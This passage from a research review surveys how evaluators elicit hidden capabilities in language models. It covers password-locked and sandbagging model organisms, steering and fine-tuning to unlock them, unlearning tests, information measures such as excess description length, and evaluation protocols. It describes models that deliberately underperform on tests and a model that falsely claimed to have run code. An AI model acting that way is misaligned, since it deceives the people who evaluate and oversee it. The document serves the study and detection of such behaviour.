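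These locks may have been unusually easy to undo, because fine-tuning had added them to models that were already trained. To check this, the experimenters trained small models from scratch on an artificial task of applying simple functions in sequence. They locked some models from the start and others only after ordinary training. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but a small number of demonstrations was still enough.

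### Comparing methods on the same locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, ICML 2025) extended the design. It compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the numbers, or activations, that a model computes internally as it processes text. It also tested circuit-broken models, whose training had redirected their activations to make the hidden capability harder to reach. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden capabilities on multiple-choice questions, but steering failed. On the hardest case, a programming task, only fine-tuning worked.

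The finding that steering fails is itself a negative finding, and it turned out to depend on the kind of steering. Hofstätter and colleagues had added a fixed vector to the activations. Le and colleagues instead set one component of the activations to the value it has when the model performs well. If h is the activation vector, v a direction of length one and t the target value, the new vector is

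h − (h·v)v + tv.

The first subtraction removes h's component along v, and the last term adds the target value in its place. In one small model, this component was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Performance stayed low until the component had moved about 61% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked value, to about 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the component to zero, a common form of steering, recovered only 26% of the gap because zero is below that threshold.

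This method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. (The share can exceed 100% if a model does better after elicitation than with the password.) On three of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and only 44%. Random changes in the same place recovered almost nothing, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the lock.

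The comparison with fine-tuning favors the new method, however, because Le and colleagues found the direction and the target value by recording the password-locked models' activations both with and without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues never used the password for elicitation. A few pairs of recordings were enough, and a direction found on school science questions also unlocked answers on other subjects. But an evaluator who has never seen the model perform well has no such recordings.

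In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) also compare a model's good and bad performance. They told four models to answer correctly in one condition and gave them a reason to answer wrongly in another. Then they looked for attention heads, small units that compute a layer's attention weights, whose activity became less correlated with that of related heads in the second condition. Switching off these heads recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were trying to answer correctly. In this experiment an evaluator could simply have removed the instruction that gave the models a reason to answer wrongly, so the method would be useful only if it also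 worked on capabilities hidden in other ways.

### Testing on facts that the training left out

When fine-tuning uses hundreds of examples, it may teach the model a capability instead of eliciting one it already has. Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a way to tell the two apart in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They studied unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something.

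The researchers start with facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They apply an unlearning method to all of these facts and split them into two groups, T and V. Next they fine-tune the model on the facts in T and test it on those in V. This training cannot have taught the model the facts in V, because they do not follow from those in T. If the model answers questions about V correctly, the unlearning must have hidden that knowledge without removing it.

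Behind this is an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, nobody could tell from the new weights which answer had been true. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as evidence. High accuracy means that the weights still contained the information. Accuracy close to guessing suggests that they did not, but does not prove it.

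The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training. After fine-tuning on T, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate on V as the original model was after the same fine-tuning, so most of the supposedly removed knowledge was still there.

This 88% is a ratio of accuracies on four-option questions, with no correction for guessing. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned model 53%, the ratio would be 88%. But guessing alone gives 25%, so the original would be 35 points above chance and the unlearned model 28, a ratio of 80%. The conclusion that most of the knowledge survived still holds, but the 88% is not directly comparable with the recovered shares in the password experiments.

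Deeb and Roger also trained a model on random birthdays for invented people. To check that learning the birthdays in T didn't help with those in V, they took a model that had seen neither group and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above chance. Evaluators who use this design should run the same check, because overlap between the groups would make teaching look like elicitation.

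The planted birthdays gave a different result from the other facts. After two of the three unlearning methods, the ratio was below 35%, which is close to what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to remove than facts from the original training. If so, a test that used only planted facts would make unlearning look more thorough than it is. The result is sensitive to small flaws in the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning did recover the facts. Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and fine-tuning then no longer recovered the facts for those two methods.

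This design cannot show that knowledge is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering the facts in T might leave those in V hidden. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger made the test harder by hiding some birthdays while keeping others accessible. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 83%.

More seriously, the design works only for facts. Programming does not divide into independent pieces, so practice on some programs will improve a model's performance on others whether or not it already had the skill. To distinguish eliciting from teaching in such cases, researchers need another measure, such as how much information the fine-tuning adds.

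### Models that never read about a subject

A good elicitation method should recover a capability that a model has and fail when the model lacks it. Testing the second requirement requires a model known to lack the capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to making one. Before training, they removed documents about biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. They then tested for that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

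*Deep Ignorance* trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. General performance did not drop noticeably. Some questions in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, could be answered without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34 to 35%, with 25% expected from guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones scored no better than chance.

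Filtering might also have removed the examples that teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions, in which case a low score could reflect under-elicitation. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Each model's score rose by about two percentage points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the difference between them.

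They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted this for all 10,000 training steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after training. Together with the password experiments, this suggests that hidden and absent capabilities respond very differently to training. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks and models, and training on articles is less direct than training on solved problems.

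O'Brien and colleagues claim resistance only up to this training budget, which they note was not large. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a few thousand more steps would cost little. Collecting good training text may be the greater obstacle, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000. With enough suitable text, a filtered model could presumably learn the subject as the unfiltered one did.

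The filtered models did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. By the standard of Greenblatt and colleagues' dictionary example, this shows that they can read, not that they know the subject. That ability may still matter for misuse, because a model with a search tool can find such abstracts. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could often search for the same information directly, in which case the model adds little.

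Another method was more misleading. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations so that they would answer 32 sample questions correctly, and the filtered models' multiple-choice scores on other questions rose surprisingly far. But the same kind of adjustment did not work when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the first adjustment had given the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. An evaluator testing an ordinary model could easily have mistaken the higher score for recovered knowledge.

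### How far planted capabilities can stand in for natural ones

A hidden capability is a useful test of an elicitation method only if it is hard enough to find. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that if almost any method can unlock a model, success shows only that the lock is weak. Prompting and further training easily unlock many password-locked models. But strengthening the lock may destroy the capability, and then even a good method would fail. Researchers can check for this by confirming that the model still performs well when given the password.

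Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their password-locked models resist clever prompts, so they say the models are a poor test of prompting methods. The models may also have made fine-tuning look more effective than it is. They had recently been trained to do each task well when they saw the password, so the skill may have been easier to recover than a naturally hidden one would be. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that deliberately underperforms in tests.

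In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer raises the general form of this objection. All the models in these experiments underperform because somebody designed them to. If natural underperformance works differently inside the model, a method that recovers capabilities hidden on purpose may not recover capabilities hidden naturally.

He replies that varied tests can lessen this worry if they support a theory of why elicitation works. On this theory, a model that already has a capability needs only a simple change to show it, so fine-tuning should make that change quickly whatever caused the underperformance, much as a few examples are enough to stop a model refusing requests. If the prediction holds for several very different kinds of concealment, it matters less whether any of them closely resembles concealment that arises naturally.

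For fine-tuning, the evidence fits this theory fairly well. Fine-tuning needed few demonstrations to recover the hidden capability, whether the trigger was a password or a change of language and notation. Locks built in from the start took more data, but not vastly more, and fine-tuning also recovered knowledge that unlearning had hidden. However, most of these experiments used models with no more than 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger ones.

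The reply works less well for steering. Le and colleagues found that a steering direction that unlocked models trained to hide a capability did not unlock models told in a prompt to hide it, and vice versa. Their method failed altogether on circuit-broken models, because later layers redirected the activations again. A steering method that reveals a capability hidden in one way may therefore miss the same capability when it is hidden in another.

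Clymer's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers can plant only capabilities they already know how to bring out, since otherwise they could not measure the score with the trigger. That score is only a lower bound on the capability, so even a method that recovers 100% of the gap may leave part of the capability hidden.

This matters most for capabilities that people cannot demonstrate well. Clymer's example is RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to imitate the experts could make it perform worse. Researchers can simulate this problem by withholding good demonstrations, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with Llama 7B, but only for skills they can already measure by other means.

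## Measuring whether a method reveals a skill or teaches it

Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts cannot show whether fine-tuning elicited a skill such as programming or taught it. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how much information a method adds to a model. They expect that eliciting a skill takes much less information than teaching it.

### Lessons from probing

The same difficulty arose earlier in probing, where researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations. To test whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, they record its activations at each word of many sentences and train the probe to predict whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. A powerful probe can learn this task from its training examples, just as fine-tuning can teach a skill, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the model represents parts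 of speech.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed using control tasks to check whether a probe reveals what a model has learned or learns the task itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. No model can have learned random labels beforehand, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Suppose two probes both get 97% of parts of speech right, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 92%. The first probe's result is better evidence about the model, because that probe is less able to learn a task by itself.

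Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers also measure description length. This is the number of bits needed to send the labels when the sender and receiver both have the activations and use a probe to predict each label. If the probe needs many examples before it predicts well, sending the labels takes more bits, so description length reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy.

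Also in 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues defined the information that a limited class of predictors can use. Let V be the class, H_V(Y) the lowest average loss its members can reach when they predict Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest when they do see X. The usable information that X carries about Y is then

H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Someone with unlimited computing power may be able to recover the whole original text from a coded message that contains no usable information for predictors that cannot break the code. The class V of predictors plays the same role here as the class E of admissible elicitation methods in a capability claim.

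Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to restricting probes. They argued that to measure how much information the activations contain, researchers should use the best probe they can find, since a weak one only gives a worse estimate. But measuring this with an unrestricted probe reveals little about the model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that a transformer's activations, taken at full precision, preserve everything in its input. A sufficiently good probe could then find in them whatever it could have found in the input itself. Models differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, and measuring that requires deciding what counts as easy.

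### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) applies description length to fine-tuning. Its measure uses the model's loss on a label, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the correct label. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 93% gives a loss of about 0.1 bits.

Suppose the training set has n examples. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i just before the model first trains on it, and let L be the average loss on new test examples once training is over. The excess description length is

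EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the questions and a copy of the original model, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, encoding each with the model's current predictions, and after each label both train their copies on that example. The sum in the formula is the number of bits sent. The term nL is the number of bits the final model would need to encode n new labels. The difference measures how much the model has learned from the training labels that it can use on new questions.

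Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 yes/no labels, and its loss starts at 1 bit per label and ends at 0.1. If the loss drops after three examples, the sender transmits 3 × 1 + 997 × 0.1 = 102.7 bits, which is 2.7 more than the 100 bits needed at the final loss. If the loss instead falls evenly over all 1,000 examples, the sender transmits about 550 bits, and the difference is about 450. The starting and final losses are the same in both cases, so comparing test results before and after training could not distinguish them.

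The two cases also differ in how EDL changes with the size of the training set:

| Training examples | EDL if the loss drops after 3 examples | Per example | EDL if the loss falls evenly | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 bits | 0.27 | 0.05 bits | 0.005 |
| 100 | 2.7 bits | 0.027 | 4.5 bits | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 bits | 0.0027 | 450 bits | 0.45 |

At 100 examples the totals are close, but the first model's loss has fallen by 0.9 bits and the second's by only 0.09, so a total is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model improved. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily when training elicits a skill, and say it may rise at first when training teaches one. One reason is that a new skill may have many parts. If a task involves 100 separate concepts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all,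 and it cannot do the whole task well until then.

Other kinds of learning can obscure this pattern. For example, a model may first learn to write "The answer is X". It learns this quickly, so EDL per example falls even if the model still has to learn the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They also show that EDL should be zero on average when the labels are random, however well the model memorises them, because memorised labels don't help with new questions.

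A few examples can be enough to elicit a skill because they only have to show the model which task it faces. "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both true answers to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example shows which kind the user wants. Donoway and colleagues add that a single yes/no label can carry far more than one bit in this way, but this is true only in exceptional cases. If a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes", a "yes" carries 10 bits and identifies the rule, but it comes up only once in 1,024 times. Averaged over both outcomes, the label carries about 0.01 bits, and no yes/no label can average more than one. Longer answers can carry much more, as Greenblatt and colleagues suggested about their programming demonstrations.

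### Measurements on language models

A cruder way to limit information is to limit how many weights training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to 50% of the gap between an original model and its fully fine-tuned version. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95%. A logistic curve fit this relationship across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

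At 16 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. Training that few weights cannot have added a large body of knowledge, so the model probably already had most of what it needed for the recovered half of the gain from full fine-tuning. The last few per cent of that gain are harder to interpret, because full fine-tuning may also have taught the model new things.

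Whether a few thousand bits is a small amount depends on how many bits teaching takes. *Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, used EDL to compare elicitation with teaching and found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best score. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions.

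Donoway and colleagues preview the results of a companion paper, probably the same one. Its models were Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model multiplication written with operator symbols, which reduced the amount of information it then needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a difference between two existing models, because the researchers themselves changed whether the model had the relevant skill.

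The companion paper also found a limit on how much information a small number of trainable weights can absorb before they do worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. With 10,000 trainable weights, that is 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and more than 10,000 for teaching. Donoway and colleagues say these limits are observations without a theoretical explanation, so an evaluator can't assume they hold for another kind of model.

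Another approach is to supply no labels. *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes giving a model examples that it has labelled itself, checking that the labels are logically consistent, and training it on the results. With about 2,000 examples, this recovered 91 to 99% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct labels. Since nobody told the model any answers, the gain is good evidence of elicitation, although the questions themselves could still have taught it something. With about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels had a larger advantage. The wider gap may be partly due to teaching, but it could also come from mistakes in the model's own labels.

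*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on how many weights training is allowed to change. The paper studies behaviours that a model exhibits only in unusual contexts, rather than missing capabilities. An earlier search had found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The researchers trained the model on examples of each behaviour while changing only a fraction of the weights in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Training 5% of the adapter's weights produced 64% of the full-adapter score for false claims, and 0% for each of the other two behaviours.

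Training all the weights removed this difference, because the model could learn any of the three behaviours that way. Training too few taught it nothing. The best fraction also varied. One planted behaviour, leaving a task unfinished, was hard to bring out by training only 5% of the weights, even in the model that had it. An evaluator who chose one fraction in advance could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about that model.

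### The shortest program that reaches a score

Prompts, training examples and changed weights all contain information, but in different forms. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program that uses the model. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the model's weights. The complexity of the task given the model is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

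C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score without the model. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. Both lengths are uncomputable, so no procedure can find them in every case. But any program that reaches the score with the model gives an upper limit on C(T_δ | θ), just as any working prompt gives a lower limit on the best score.

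Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs for three open models (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B). Each program contained a prompt, training examples or the weights of an adapter. They used the model itself to compress prompts and examples, so text that the model already predicts well takes few bits. This suits the purpose because a textbook on a language the model doesn't know would add much more to a program's length than a textbook of familiar material.

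On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no adaptation. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. The public test set has 1,319 problems, so the program has about 3.3 bits per problem, too few to store most of the answers. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

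The experimenters also tried untrained versions of two models. With random weights, Olmo3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K with any program, but after its original training it could reach 67.6%. On an instruction-following test, the untrained network reached 26.6% and the trained one 68.5%, so some of that score did not depend on anything the model had learned.

The highest scores sometimes required enormous programs. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K stopped rising only when programs reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. The model's 3 billion weights take up about as much space at 16 bits each, so a program of that length could replace the whole model, and it would be odd to say that it had merely elicited a skill. After the developers trained the models further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model's scores. However, that training included practice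 problems for both tests, which may explain part of the change.

This approach also offers a new answer to the dispute over whether probes should be kept simple. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned only a model's output layer, much as a simple probe would, and concluded from the poor results that reasoning requires more than superficial changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that this method produced neither short programs nor high scores compared with the alternatives. They see no reason to count only knowledge that such a layer can read, and in their framework a complicated method is acceptable as long as it takes few bits to describe.

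### Repeated sampling

An evaluator can also change nothing about the model and simply let it try many times. Researchers usually report the result as pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its problems. The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose model A solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, while model B solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. At k = 1, A scores 1% and B scores 45%. At k = 1,000, A scores more than 99.9% and B scores 50%.

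Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal when they compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programs that passed tests. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

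Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones. To check whether the base models were just guessing, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with low success rates. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. The base model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained one, although that comparison covered only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised scores even when models had many attempts at each problem, so Yue and colleagues believe it can teach new ways of reasoning.

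They acknowledge that choosing tokens at random would eventually produce any answer, and reply that the base models succeeded at realistic values of k, such as 128 or 1,024. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, without requiring anyone to identify which one. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a million attempts. Identifying that answer among the million takes about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

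Whoever checks the answers supplies those bits, so a rare success is useful only to someone who can recognise it. The same scale measures how much the model contributed. UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary system that picks each token at random, gives a particular three-token answer once in 125 trillion attempts, or about 47 bits. If a language model gives that answer once in a million attempts, the model has contributed 27 of the 47 bits and the checker supplies the other 20.

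### Whether reinforcement learning elicits or teaches

Reinforcement learning uses the checker's verdicts to change the weights. Each right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and much less when success is rare. A million verdicts carry only about 21 bits in total at a success rate of one in a million, but could carry a million bits at a rate of one in two. The information available therefore ranges from almost nothing to enough for substantial teaching. Donoway and colleagues say EDL needs further work before it can cover reinforcement learning, so it doesn't yet show how much of this information a model absorbs.

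*KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information and answer questions. After training, its best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. The model may have learned new skills, but it could also have become more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 5% to 40%, the trained model would solve it within two attempts 64% of the time, and the base model would solve it within sixteen attempts 56% of the time. Comparing the two models over many more attempts would be more informative.

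*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made such a comparison with a training method called MaxRL. Each model had 4,096 attempts at each problem, and the trained model solved three problems at least once that the base model never solved. Luck may explain part of the difference. If both models had a success rate of one in 4,096 on a problem, each would fail every attempt 37% of the time. But the base model also gave low probability to MaxRL's solutions, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found, which makes luck a less likely explanation for all three.

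A model might also acquire a new skill by combining ones it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as f and g but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models apply the functions in sequence, including in new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with three to five parts when earlier training had included two-part problems. When earlier training had included only the separate skills, reinforcement learning on the longer problems brought no improvement.

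*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on two mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but most could not combine them. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These failures show that training on the separate skills often isn't enough, but they don't show what reinforcement learning on the combined problems would have achieved.

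*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) may explain why such experiments disagree. The researchers trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. When the key has failed several times, the best choice is to try the other tool, and the researchers controlled how often the training games showed this. During reinforcement learning, the model made a group of attempts at each problem. Training on a group could encourage switching tools only if the model switched and won in at least one of those attempts.

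The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted how often runs learned to switch. One run in ten learned it when the expected number was about 10, half did at about 35, and nine in ten did at about 80. When the games had shown the switch in at most one of every 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. The researchers then gave 20 new runs at the one-in-232 level four or eight times the budget, and 15 succeeded, almost exactly as predicted. Someone who had seen only the first experiment could have concluded that reinforcement learning could not bring out the skill.

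Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples its attempts in groups of eight. Reaching 35 groups with at least one success would take about 44,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts. These numbers are only illustrative, because the threshold depends on the training method and the size of the model. But they suggest why *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on physics problems rarely fixed what the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. In an extreme case, Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model so that it produced tokens from a fixed random distribution, which left reinforcement learning with no successes to reward.

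Unsuccessful runs in the puzzle experiment also reduced the already small probability of switching tools by between a quarter and a half, because the training kept rewarding the key, which usually worked. A similar process could explain why Yue and colleagues' trained models solved fewer problems at large k. In successful runs, the model learned a general habit of switching after failure. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the nine rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

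Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning on a modest budget mostly strengthens what a model already does occasionally. With a larger budget or a useful general habit, however, training can produce answers that the base model would almost never have given, so the experiments do not establish that the base model's abilities are a fixed limit. Whether this counts as eliciting or teaching depends on how often a model must succeed to count as having the skill.

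### From a number of bits to a verdict

Measurements in bits make that question more precise, but EDL depends on the training algorithm. In the example with 1,000 labels, a learning rate that is far too low could make a model with a hidden skill improve so slowly that the result would be close to 450 bits instead of 2.7. A high figure may therefore mean only that the training was inefficient. The order of the examples can also change the result, so Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting how much the result varies.

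A low figure can also be misleading, because a model can learn something new that takes few bits to describe. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model a secret four-digit code. The code carries only about 13 bits, but the model didn't know it before. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition handles this case correctly, because writing down the code takes about 13 bits with or without the model. The difference is zero, which means the model contained no information about the code. But applying the definition requires the length of the shortest program without the model, and they say they have no good way to estimate that for real tasks.

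EDL also counts only the labels, since the imaginary receiver already has the questions. If every training question opened with a page from a textbook, the model could learn from those pages while EDL counted only the short answers. EDL would not count a textbook placed in a prompt at all, because no training takes place. Program length includes the text of a prompt but not the effort of finding a good one. It also excludes the Python libraries that a program uses, so measured lengths could change if the standard set of libraries changed. That matters more for a program of 545 bytes than for one of several gigabytes.

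A dangerous skill that applies to very few questions could look trivial on a broad test, because the result is averaged over all the questions. If fine-tuning teaches a rule that improves the loss by 1 bit on 1% of questions, the rule adds only about 0.01 bits per question to the average improvement. Evaluators should therefore measure such a skill on questions that need it.

Even an accurate measurement only gives the degree to which a model already had a skill, so a yes/no claim that it had the skill requires a threshold. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to set that threshold from program length and score, and they decline to choose one. Comparing the model with one known to lack the skill reduces the need for a universal threshold. If the tested model needs 500 bits to reach a certain score and the comparison model needs 50,000, an evaluator can reasonably call the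 training elicitation. If the tested model needs 20,000, it probably had part of the skill already, and the evaluator should report both figures rather than a yes/no answer.

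## How evaluators and regulators choose which methods count

Nobody has found a general threshold between eliciting a skill and teaching one, but evaluators still have to advise companies and governments about particular models. They decide which methods count by asking who might use or attack the model, what access those people would have and how much they could spend.

### Whose methods the test has to cover

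A model that cannot do a task for a member of the public may be able to do it for a thief who has copied its weights. The member of the public can only type questions into a website. A programmer with a paid account can also build a scaffold and buy millions of tokens. The thief can do all of this and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.

A negative finding that covers everything the thief could do also covers the other two. But among real adversaries, there isn't always one who can do everything the others can. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A chemist who cannot program and a programmer who knows no chemistry can each do things the other cannot, so a test that imitates one of them may miss what the other could achieve.

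When the concern is misuse, choosing the class this way makes the line between eliciting a skill and teaching it less important. If an attacker could obtain a public manual and afford to train the model on it, that method belongs in the class, because the danger is the same whether the training elicited the skill or taught it. The concern is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it, so a prompt that contains the whole solution still does not belong, because an attacker who already has the solution doesn't need the model.

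### Standing in for a person or for the model

Writing for Redwood Research, Clymer describes elicitation as a substitution in which the developer replaces an untrusted person or model with a test team or test model that is at least as dangerous. He separates two purposes that evaluators often pursue with the same techniques. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most harm the model itself might do if something in deployment unlocks behaviour it did not show in the test.

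Whether a test team can stand in for human adversaries depends mainly on labour and skill. Clymer thinks a team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would probably be larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try to misuse the model. But no team can stand in for all machine-learning researchers, who may over time publish scaffolds and training methods that make an unchanged model much more dangerous.

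Clymer suggests that developers forecast improvements in elicitation methods or repeat their tests as the methods advance. The test team can read the same publications as terrorists, so each new test can include the published methods terrorists could use. Repeating a test is useful only if the developer can still act on the result, for example by withdrawing the model, which works only if nobody has copied the weights.

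Generalization-bounding elicitation must account for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A developer might prompt a helpful-only version of the model, trained to comply with every request. Clymer expects this training to remove habits that affect many tasks, such as a general reluctance to cause harm, because it will include some of those tasks. But the training may miss underperformance on just one or two important tasks.

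The developer can then fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability itself, but this may not correct underperformance on every task either. Suppose the developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, and training on the other tasks may not have corrected the problem.

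An attacker's budget is not a useful guide here, because no attacker is doing the eliciting. The difference between eliciting and teaching also matters again. Clymer notes that even GPT-2 could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. If a model did so after training on exactly that task, the result would show little about what it would have done by itself. Training on tasks less like the test reduces the risk of teaching the behavior, but it gives the model more room to underperform only on the test.

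### METR's procedure

METR (2024) wrote guidelines for testing whether a model can carry out long tasks on its own. The guidelines are meant to let evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work first.

Evaluators start with separate development and test sets of tasks. They may use the development set as often as they like to improve their prompts, scaffold and training, but they keep the test set for the final measurement. If the score is much higher on the development set than on the test set, METR treats the difference as a sign that the method has become too specific to the development tasks.

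The next step is basic elicitation. At a minimum, evaluators fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They let it write a chain of thought and use a command line, and they give it a way to handle tasks too long for it to read at once. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the best one.

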